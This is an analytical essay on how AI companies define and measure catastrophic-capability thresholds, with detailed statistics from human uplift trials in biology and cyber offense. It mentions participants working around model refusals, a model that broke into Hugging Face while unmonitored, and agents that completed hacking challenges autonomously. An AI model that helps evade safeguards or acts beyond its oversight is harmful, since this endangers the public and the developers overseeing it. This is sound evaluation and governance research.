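Under OpenAI's definition, a model that makes a known weapon by itself counts as Critical, even though it only carries out a given plan. The definition covers known weapons because it includes the word "regulated", and governments regulate agents they already know about. OpenAI has good reason to include such a model, because it would remove the need for people with hands-on skills. But as a result, a Critical rating in biology would not show that a model can devise anything.

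A model that devises new threats that don't work crosses no threshold. This is also defensible, because an idea that doesn't work does little direct harm. But a model's ability to devise threats could grow for some time without affecting any rating, then quickly become dangerous once people or other AI systems can test its ideas.

In the last example, OpenAI's definition does not specify whether the expert or the model has the idea. A model that only solved practical problems in an expert's own design could still "enable" the expert. CB-2 would not cover this model, because the team still needs its specialist. A Critical verdict and a CB-2 verdict therefore mean different things, even when two companies reach them from similar tests.

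Finding an unknown software flaw (a zero-day) and devising an attack strategy are also different abilities. A model could find thousands of new flaws of familiar kinds without any strategy for using them, or combine well-known weaknesses into a campaign that nobody has tried without finding a zero-day. OpenAI blurs this difference when it gives operations with "novel zero-days" as an example of novel operations. Novelty also appears below the top level, since OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists "technical novelty" in finding and exploiting flaws among the examples for Tier 2, the equivalent of High.

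OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical because the model could find flaws and parts of working attacks, but could not carry out a whole attack on a well-protected target by itself. When OpenAI later rated Astra Critical, it did not state which of the two conditions the model met. It said that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without anyone directing it. That description closely matches the zero-day condition, so the rating alone is not evidence that Astra can devise a novel strategy from a high-level goal.

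Even OpenAI's clearest statement of the distinction requires the model to both devise a strategy and execute it. A model that devised excellent plans for human hackers to carry out would not meet that condition, although it could be just as dangerous.

### Thresholds that are hard to measure

Critics of such policies argue that when a threshold is hard to measure, companies tend to say their models haven't crossed it. Companies usually want to release their models, and vague wording gives them room to do so. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that the High level in biology does not specify whether a model has to enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Among ten million people with a basic technical background, 0.01% would be 1,000 people. The commentary also objects that High in cybersecurity requires "automating" attacks, although AI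 might massively help human hackers well before it can do that. It said the Critical level in cybersecurity sounded "extremely high", but a model reached that level less than 17 months after OpenAI published the definition.

Anthropic has acknowledged this difficulty with its threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two later revisions of the policy changed the threshold's definition. CB-2 seems at least as hard to judge, since nobody can responsibly test whether a model would help a team develop and deploy a real weapon.

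The available tests are also better at showing that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. OpenAI notes in its Frontier Governance Framework that failing some of these tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them does not prove that it has. When a model passes, experts have to judge whether it has reached the threshold.

The companies largely make that judgment themselves. At OpenAI, an internal group makes recommendations, the leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy make the final decision. Anthropic requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Crossing CB-2 does not trigger a review, but the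 Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in Anthropic's governance, can request one at any time.

Companies can reply that they do not wait for proof. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In August 2026, it tightened controls for Astra before it had decided that the model was Critical. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold that would have required one. It has also applied protections without declaring that a model had crossed the CB-2 threshold.

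When a company is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold, adding protections as a precaution is a good answer if they are the same ones a declaration would have triggered, because the public is then no less protected. This is easier when the protections already exist, as they do for ASL-3, than when crossing the threshold would mean halting development. However, extra filters on one company's model don't alert governments and competitors that a dangerous ability has arrived, as a declaration would.

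Taking precautions also depends on suspecting that a model has the ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI now monitors all tool-using tests, and one major kind of training, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that this monitoring requires extra computing power equal to about 20% of what it uses to run the monitored models.

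The protections required at CB-2 also have to cover more of what trained scientists do. Filters built to stop novices are not enough, since filters of this kind hardly hindered the scientists working on new toxic compounds.

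## How is help with a known plan measured?

OpenAI's High threshold in biology and Anthropic's CB-1 both depend on whether a model helps people with little training make known weapons. The most direct test is a human uplift trial. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early one, in which 100 people worked on questions about biological threats with or without GPT-4.

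### From the task to the grading

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they ask them either to plan something dangerous on paper or to carry out something harmless that takes similar skills. OpenAI took the first approach. Specialists wrote five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and based each on a different agent so that nobody could combine the answers into a working plan.

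Paper tasks are easier to organize and leave people free to choose their own approach. But *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) reports that many practitioners consider them "highly dubious as a proxy for realistic threat pathways". A harmless laboratory task also tests practical skill, though it may be easier than the real thing. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people tried basic laboratory procedures. There was no sign that Claude helped, but the people without it did surprisingly well, which left little room for improvement. A task that nobody can finish is just as uninformative, so researchers try tasks out on a few people first.

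Vaccaro and colleagues want evidence that performance on a stand-in task predicts performance on other tasks. They would describe tasks along many dimensions, measure how similar they are, and accept a stand-in only if performance on it explains at least a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks. That would be an improvement, but applying the result to a dangerous task would still require assuming that the pattern found in harmless tasks holds there.

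OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. The students were older and better educated than OpenAI had expected, so it drew no strong conclusions about students in general. Other trials have used a company's own employees or people with security clearances, who may know more than many attackers would. Colleagues may also help one another in trials meant to measure what each can do alone.

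Half of each group, chosen at random, then got GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the other half got only the internet. If people had chosen for themselves, the more skilled or eager ones might have picked GPT-4, and nobody could have separated the effect of their skill or eagerness from the effect of the model.

The internet-only group could not use any generative AI, including the AI features of search engines, and a supervisor watched the experts' screens. Keeping a group away from AI is harder now that AI-written text and AI summaries are widespread online. In a trial lasting weeks, participants can also consult a chatbot at home. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) counts such contamination among the main threats to a trial's conclusions. Contamination usually narrows the gap between the groups, which makes the model look less helpful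 than it is.

The experts used a version of GPT-4 without refusals, while the students used the ordinary one and spent a lot of time trying to get around its safeguards. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts'. A trial with safeguards shows how much the public product helps, while a trial without them shows how much the model could help if they failed. Because OpenAI gave each group a different version, it could not tell whether the experts gained more because of their training or because the model answered them.

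Participants also need to know how to use the model. OpenAI taught everyone how to write good prompts and spot invented answers. McCaslin and colleagues recommend training both groups, since training only one might also teach that group some biology. Even so, some people in OpenAI's trial had GPT-4 and never consulted it, while others relied on it entirely and ignored the web. OpenAI didn't intervene, arguing that a real attacker might also dismiss the tool. This is reasonable for estimating typical use, but a determined attacker could spend months learning to use the model, far longer than the afternoon a participant gets.

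OpenAI's sessions lasted up to five hours, and most people finished in about three. Longer trials allow people to learn from mistakes, but they cost more and give participants more chances to break the rules. Paying participants bonuses for good work helps imitate an attacker's motivation, but it also rewards cheating.

Finally, specialists scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4, so they could not favor the answers they expected to be better. But blind grading cannot remove every advantage of AI-written text. People with GPT-4 gave longer, more detailed answers, and OpenAI could not tell whether they had found more information or only written more of it down.

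### Reading the result

Suppose 80 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task, half of them with AI. These figures are invented.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 40 |
| Successes | 10 | 4 |
| Success rate | 25% | 10% |

The difference in success rates is 15 percentage points, and the uplift ratio is 2.5. Some studies instead report odds, which are successes divided by failures. Here the odds are 10 to 30 with AI and 4 to 36 without it, so AI multiplies the odds by 3 but the success rate by only 2.5. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol. Their success rate was therefore less than 4.7 times as high, and the result applies to writing a protocol, not carrying one out.

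Another 80 people would give somewhat different numbers. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. For the difference it is roughly

15 ± 1.96 × 100 × √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 40 + 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 40) ≈ 15 ± 16 percentage points

The data are therefore compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of 31 points. The interval for the ratio runs from about 0.9 to 7. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Here the figure is about 8%, so this trial "found no significant uplift", even though AI may have more than doubled the success rate.

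A trial's power is its chance of finding a statistically significant difference when a real difference of a given size exists. If AI truly raises the success rate from 10% to 25%, standard formulas give the following figures.

| People in each group | Power |
|---|---|
| 40 | 42% |
| 55 | 54% |
| 100 | 80% |
| 164 | 95% |

With 40 people in each group, the trial would miss this effect more than half the time. Many real trials are not much bigger. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers about 16 uplift studies in several fields. The median study had 110 participants, or 55 in each of two equal groups.

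Methodologists disagree about how strict the statistical tests should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, to guard against false alarms. With 40 people in each group, that would cut the power from 42% to about 14%. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm, and recommend 95% power at the 5% level. They seem right for a test meant to warn of catastrophe, although high power makes trials expensive. They also object to treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. A developer who wants to claim safety should set a limit in advance, say a gain of 10 points, and show that the plausible range for the gain lies below it, which the invented trial could not do either.

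Ratios can mislead when few people succeed without AI. If 1 person in 1,000 succeeds without AI and 5 in 1,000 succeed with it, the ratio is 5, twice as high as in the first example, even though the success rates differ by only 0.4 percentage points. The ratio is also based on only six successes, and one more in the internet-only group would cut it to 2.5.

### Two early trials

GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on OpenAI's ten-point scale, and the students' by 0.25. It raised average completeness scores by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift".

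The analysis made real effects hard to detect. OpenAI compared five measures on five tasks for two kinds of participants, which makes 50 comparisons, with about 25 people in each group. Making more comparisons raises the chance that at least one will look significant by luck, so OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, in this case lowering it from 5% to 0.1%. OpenAI notes that the gain in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. It also acknowledges that a trial of this size could detect only very large effects. A larger trial would have cost more and taught more people about biological threats.

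Answers in both groups scored low for innovation, perhaps because people stuck to techniques they knew would work. OpenAI did not test whether GPT-4 could help create a novel threat. It expected AI to improve access to information about known threats before it could help create new ones.

The next trial, described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), had far fewer people but a much better model. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without safeguards.

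| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but close enough that Anthropic could not rule out needing stronger protections. Every participant's plan still contained critical failures, meaning errors serious enough to make it fail.

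The ratio of 5 was a poor alarm level for this trial because the internet-only group averaged 25%, so even a perfect score with Claude would have given a ratio of 4. Anthropic also named a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alarm level. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible to reach, since the largest possible gain was 75 points.

Anthropic also does not explain what the ± figures represent. If they are 95% confidence intervals, the true ratio for Opus 4 could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to more than 4, which could put it below or above the 2.8 limit. A trial this small could justify caution, which is how Anthropic used it, but not confidence that the model was safe. Few companies were publishing anything comparable. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies and credited only Anthropic with such a trial.

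### The Threshold Exceedance Criteria

A trial cannot show that a model has crossed a threshold unless someone has decided what result would count as crossing it. Amazon's safety framework refers to "expert-level, interactive instruction" that gives non-experts "material uplift" and enables them to "reliably produce and deploy" a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objected that this wording leaves open how much uplift is material. In July 2026, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, proposed an answer in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, which splits the threshold into separate conditions called the Threshold Exceedance Criteria.

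| Part | Condition |
|---|---|
| Participants | Have taken at least one relevant college course, but have not completed a degree in the field |
| Scope of the plan | Covers several stages, from obtaining materials to using the weapon |
| Scope of the weapon | Could cause at least 100 casualties |
| Material uplift | The model improves at least one measure of the plans by a significant and sufficiently large amount |
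| Expert-level instruction | Specialists rate at least 10% of the sampled output as equal to an expert's teaching, or better |
| Practical instruction | More than 70% of the plans made with the model drew on scientific or technical instructions from it |
| Reliability | The plans' estimated chances of success reach the historical rate for such plots |

The nuclear part differs slightly in that participants need no coursework but may have taken up to two courses in nuclear science, and the task concerns smuggling material, not causing casualties.

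The first three conditions describe a valid test, and the other four describe the model's performance. A model exceeds the threshold only if it meets all four performance conditions. Gupta and colleagues exclude complete beginners because beginners could not act on the instructions. They also exclude more skilled people, partly because existing expertise would inflate the measured effect. But if people are assigned to groups at random, both groups should include experts, so their expertise should not inflate the effect. The better reason to exclude them is that Amazon's threshold concerns non-experts.

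To apply the criteria, the researchers invited more than 7,000 people, and 527 produced usable results. Each participant was assigned a fictional attacker to imitate, a weapon, a target and a budget, and had to write the rest of the plan. On the first day, some worked with a pre-release AI model and others with an ordinary search engine. One of the groups without the model returned on a second day to revise its plans with the model's help. Two technical and two operational specialists graded each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model, and others joined when these graders disagreed.

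The design measures two kinds of help. "Generative uplift" is the difference between plans that people wrote from scratch with and without the model, and "revisionist uplift" is the difference between the returning group's plans before and after revision. Generative uplift is not evidence that the model can devise a new threat, since the participants started with the weapon and the target, and their task was closer to filling in the missing steps.

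Uplift counted as material only if at least one measure rose significantly in both comparisons, after a Bonferroni correction, and by at least 10% of its scale (10 points on a scale from 0 to 100%).

| Type of weapon | Material uplift | Output rated expert-level or better | Estimated chance of delivery | Historical rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 26% |
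| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear (smuggling material) | No | 26% | 8% | 17% |

Only the radiological plans met every condition. Gupta and colleagues report that developers then trained the model to correct the problem and updated its filters, and that it no longer exceeded the thresholds in a new test.

The chemical results show why a trial needs a comparison group. Specialists rated most of the model's chemical output as expert-level, yet people who used it did not write materially better plans than the comparison group. Red-teamers who looked only at the model's answers could easily have concluded that it gave dangerous help.

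The low threshold for radiological plans makes the verdict on them less clear-cut. The threshold for delivery is the historical success rate, which is based on three successes among 42 plots and is the lowest of the four. Radiological plans would have fallen short of the 26% required of biological ones. Using historical rates this way sets a lower threshold for a type of attack that has usually failed, although past failure doesn't make an AI model's help more dangerous.

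The measure of revisionist uplift has a bigger weakness. Nobody returned on the second day to revise a plan without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from four more hours of work. The extra time alone cannot make a model fail the test, because uplift has to appear in both comparisons. But under the same rule, a model that greatly helps people write new plans still passes if it does little to improve existing ones. The study found that the two kinds of help can move in opposite directions.

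Nobody carried out the plans, so the estimated chances of success are the specialists' predictions. Gupta and colleagues accept this as unavoidable. Their criteria make such studies easier to compare and harder to reinterpret later, but the cut-offs of 10% and 70% are still judgments.

### Trials and automated evaluations

Automated evaluations avoid most of these difficulties because they need no participants. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* argues for them partly because they are much cheaper than laboratory trials. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, sees a smaller difference in cost. The 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million. By METR's figures, one virology benchmark cost about $0.4 million to develop, and LAB-Bench, a broader set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million.

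The two views are compatible if the cost of building a test is counted separately from the cost of running it. Once a benchmark exists, testing another model costs little, whereas a new trial needs new participants. But Epoch AI found that models quickly reach the top scores, so a developer may have to pay for a new benchmark before getting much use out of the old one.

Speed is a bigger problem for trials. The laboratory trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, while companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Companies may also update a model during a study, so early and late participants use different systems. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the version in advance, but then the model they test will be out of date when the results appear.

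Trials are more valid because they measure what people can do, not only what a model knows. In the laboratory trial, novices with AI were not significantly more likely to complete the core tasks, although one of the models had outperformed 94% of virologists on questions about their own specialties. Zhang, Knight and colleagues found large gains for novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, but the novices completed those tasks on a computer. The type of task can evidently matter as much as whether people take part.

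A trial can also underestimate a model if the participants use it badly. METR reports that 40% of the participants in the laboratory trial never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped the models diagnose failed experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest testing the model alone as well. If it scores higher alone than people do with its help, they are probably not using it well, and better user training or software could raise the risk even if the model stays the same. This comparison works for written plans but not for laboratory work, which a chatbot cannot do by itself.

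The Los Alamos pilot was too small for significant results, but Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that observing how people use an AI system is valuable in itself. Their observations suggested several stages where controls might hinder misuse but not legitimate work.

METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using the results to check the benchmarks that companies run on every model in between. It accepts trial results that arrive after a model's release only if the company can still tighten its safeguards. This excludes models with downloadable weights, because nobody can recall them.

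Vaccaro and colleagues would go further and use benchmark scores to predict uplift:

Predicted uplift = β₁ × score on benchmark 1 + β₂ × score on benchmark 2 + …

Past trials would determine the weights β, and a company would run a new trial only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift crossed a set limit. So far, there are few comparable trials for estimating the weights. The formula also needs benchmarks on which models can still improve. Once a model gets nearly every question right, its successor cannot score much higher, so the predicted uplift will barely change even if the new model can help much more.

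## What have trials with people found?

In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps untrained people do laboratory biology, with 153 novices in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and results. Participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from fields related to biology, so many were close to the people with basic training whom CB-1 describes.

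All 153 participants first had four hours of training in how to use AI. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including GPT-5 once it came out partway through the trial, and the models' safety filters were off. The trial had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

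Five tasks together represented the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers told participants what to produce and gave them an equipped laboratory, but no instructions. Participants had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

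Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, the preregistered measure of success. The uplift ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely. In percentage points, a standard formula for small counts gives an interval from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 7. So the models of mid-2025 apparently did not give novices the 10-point gain that Righetti assumed for AI coaching, at least within eight weeks.

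The trial was large enough to detect the difference its designers expected, between success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The 30 forecasters and 47 experts whom Parry and colleagues surveyed beforehand predicted lower rates, 12% and 27%. But the internet group had so few successes that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Righetti, who helped run the trial, writes for METR that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. He also values it for showing what novices can do without AI, which experts had disagreed about.

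The secondary results suggest AI helped a little. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, and that difference was significant. AI users also finished this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

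Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* expresses "some confidence there was not a large effect", which seems a fair reading of both results.

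Participants were not very impressed with the AI's help. People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. Between the second week and the last, AI users came to think less of its help, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them. The heaviest users of AI did no better at cell culture than the lightest.

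The trial was in some ways easier than a real project, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one continuous piece of work. But a determined person could take longer than eight weeks or also use specialized software, so Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

### Unskilled hands or bad advice

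Poor manual skill may not fully explain why the novices failed at the bench despite having models with extensive knowledge of biology. The internet group's only lead was on a task that involved important work on a computer. Before starting in the laboratory, participants had to choose the right materials from a set and a suitable method for combining them.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organization RAND, which found that many people in the AI group had requested several sets of materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Hong and colleagues had counted requests. Of the 77 people in the group, 60 requested materials, and 56 of those requests were counted as correct. Only 12 people completed the task, so 44 of those who had made correct requests seemed to have failed through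 lack of practical skill. The SecureBio and RAND researchers read participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks, and recounted according to what each person used in their last attempt.

| Outcome for people with AI | Number |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong materials | 27 |
| Used the right materials with the wrong method | 4 |
| Used the right materials and method, but failed | 17 |
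| Succeeded | 12 |

33 people chose correctly, and 29 of them also used a method that could have worked. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 ended up attempting something that could not have worked, however skilled they were. In the conversations, the models often gave incorrect advice. Some of the failure that seemed to come from a lack of practical skill therefore came from the plans participants were following.

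Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 succeeded in the laboratory, or 41%, compared with 12 out of 56, or 21%, on the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as the highest plausible figure, since some of those who used the wrong materials would presumably have failed with the right ones too. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful or more able than the rest. And because the recount is based on each person's last attempt, someone who failed with the right materials and then switched to the wrong ones would count as having chosen badly. Even without these problems, 29 people are too few for a precise figure, and the 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 59%. If the 41% did apply to all 60 people who requested materials, perfect advice would have produced about 25 successes instead of 12.

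The recount helps explain why people with AI failed, but because it covers only the AI group, it can't show whether they chose better or worse than people who used a search engine. By the original count, which used looser criteria, the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, though the AI group did so sooner.

Newer models do better on the same questions. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes that models made in mid-2025. In one of their examples, an older model recommends the wrong materials and method, while a newer one recommends the right ones. The newer models also handle poorly written prompts much better, which matters for novices, who often don't know what to ask. The researchers think a new trial could find more uplift for these reasons. Better advice would not necessarily have helped the 17 people who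 failed with a workable plan, though a model better at diagnosing failed experiments might have helped some of them.

The reanalysis is relevant to the dispute about tacit knowledge. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on people's lack of laboratory experience to prevent misuse, which can require only basic skills. The cell culture results give them some support. Researchers had expected that task to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices without AI managed it. But this was only one task, and most people failed at the next one even with a workable plan. For now, the evidence supports the weaker claim that inexperience stops fewer people than the trial's main result suggests.

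### Similar models, but no laboratory

Zhang and colleagues found their large gains on computer-based tasks with much the same generation of models. Their study had two groups of novices. Ten people without a background in science or engineering answered six sets of written questions over two months, switching between using AI and working without it. Another 47, who had such a background and could program, typically did one longer task each, either with AI or without. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

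Novices' accuracy was about 5% without AI and a little over 17% with it, roughly three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the factor by which AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight sets of tasks.

Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of troubleshooting questions, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts who used the internet but no AI scored 22%. On a test about human pathogens, the corresponding scores were 10%, 41% and 31%. On a test of molecular biology, experts scored higher, with 33% against 25% for novices with AI. These comparisons are less reliable than they might seem from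 the number of questions, because the same ten people gave all the novices' answers to the written tests. Some participants in the study also had experience in evaluating language models. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so their scores are not the best an expert could achieve.

The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, a model without a human partner scored 49%, almost twice the score of novices who had models to help them. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, but deferring would be unwise in the laboratory, where trusting a model's choice of materials could ruin weeks of work. The novices were also bad at knowing when they were right. Those who said they were completely certain averaged only about 45% with AI and 35% without it.

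Scale AI, which ran the study with SecureBio and university researchers, presents it as evidence that AI can sometimes reduce years of study to hours. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, objects that 17% is still a low level of competence, that participants did no laboratory work, and that the only task that really tested dangerous abilities gave the noisiest results.

The scores are low partly because the questions were hard, since the experts also got most of them wrong. But a person who relied on these answers in a real project would soon run into problems. Zhang and colleagues accept the objection about laboratory work and call the link to such work an urgent open question.

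The third objection seems to refer to a long virology task, on which people with AI scored 53% and people without it scored 58%, a difference too small to mean much. This was the only set of tasks on which AI users did no better. The researchers gave participants, but not the models, the published paper on which the task was based, and accidentally left out part of the instructions. Some models also refused to help. These problems make the task weak evidence either way, so the study shows little about long, dangerous tasks in particular.

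Zhang and colleagues also report that about 90% of the AI users gave no sign of difficulty getting around the models' safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards hardly hindered anyone. But users whose questions never triggered a refusal would have had no difficulty to report, so the figure does not show that 90% of users could defeat a safeguard.

Differences in the tasks may partly explain why the two studies got different results. A model's correct answer completes the task in a written test, but only gets a novice in the laboratory to the next step. That cannot be the whole explanation, because many of Active Site's participants had gone wrong while still choosing their materials on a computer. The users' skills may also matter. The biggest gain in the computer-based study, from 17% to 78%, was on a coding task, and the people who did it knew how to program.

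### A pilot with ten people

The Los Alamos pilot that Romero-Severson and colleagues published in December 2025 was far smaller. Ten employees each had two attempts at the three-day task. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model.

On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had finished. The researchers' analysis of the finished samples confirmed the intended product for three people with AI and two without. In this pilot, the group with AI therefore had three times as many successes on the first attempt, a third more after two attempts, and half more when only confirmed products are counted. With groups this small, even the gap on the first attempt would occur by chance about half the time.

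Specialists also helped people who got stuck, so the success rates are higher than novices would have achieved alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues found the task too easy for people without AI and recommend one that hardly anyone can finish unaided. Active Site's tasks were too hard even with AI. Scoring each segment of the work separately, which Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend, avoids much of this problem.

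### Biologists writing a protocol

People with more training might make better use of what a model knows. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to only a limited number of partners, describes a trial with PhD-level biologists who had no background in weapons or biodefense. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult but already published virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

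| Who wrote the protocols | Number of protocols | Average critical failures out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet. Anthropic had treated an average below 1.8 critical failures as a sign of notable ability, and no group came near it. The best protocols written with Mythos Preview and with Opus 4.6 each had two critical failures.

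None of these protocols would have worked as written, so the fall in the average number of errors does not mean that the chance of success rose. Fewer errors do leave less work for anyone who could find and correct the rest. It is hard to tell from the trial how many people could do that, because the participants were trained biologists and had left those errors in. Anthropic adds that even experts would find it difficult to carry out a perfect protocol for this procedure.

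Groups of ten or twelve also give inconsistent results. Biologists using Opus 4.6 did worse than a different group had done with its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The newer model may have been less useful for this task, but the Opus 4.5 group also had four days to spend their 16 hours, while the Opus 4.6 group had three. The result for Mythos Preview working alone also raises doubt about the value of such trials. If the model writes protocols about as good by itself as biologists write with its help, the biologists add little, and testing the model alone would have given much the same answer at lower cost.

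### Hacking by novices and technical people

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run a trial in computer security, which Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave 157 people three challenges, each requiring a complete attack on a practice system. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers compared novices with technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

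On the easiest challenge, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points, and the share of technical participants by 5. Novices who finished with AI were 2.2 times as fast as those who finished without it, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. Almost nobody in either group completed the harder challenges, with or without AI. Most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant, so the larger gain for novices only weakly supports the view that AI helps people less when they already have the skills.

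AI helped novices most with the first questions in each challenge. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the models gave people some basic skills, or enough motivation to keep going, without making them much better at every later step. In Active Site's trial, AI users likewise started more of the work and got further with it but did not finish more often. Such help could still affect risk by increasing the number of people who try.

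Unlike Active Site, RAND tested models that sometimes refused requests. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those participants needed three or more further messages to deal with the refusal. The same models might therefore have helped more without safeguards.

These results were out of date within months. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running its models as agents, using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge in less than an hour, for less than $20 in total. People with chatbots had spent up to eight hours on the harder challenges and almost always failed. The agents' instructions contained no real knowledge of hacking, and a person had to step in only when a process got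 stuck.

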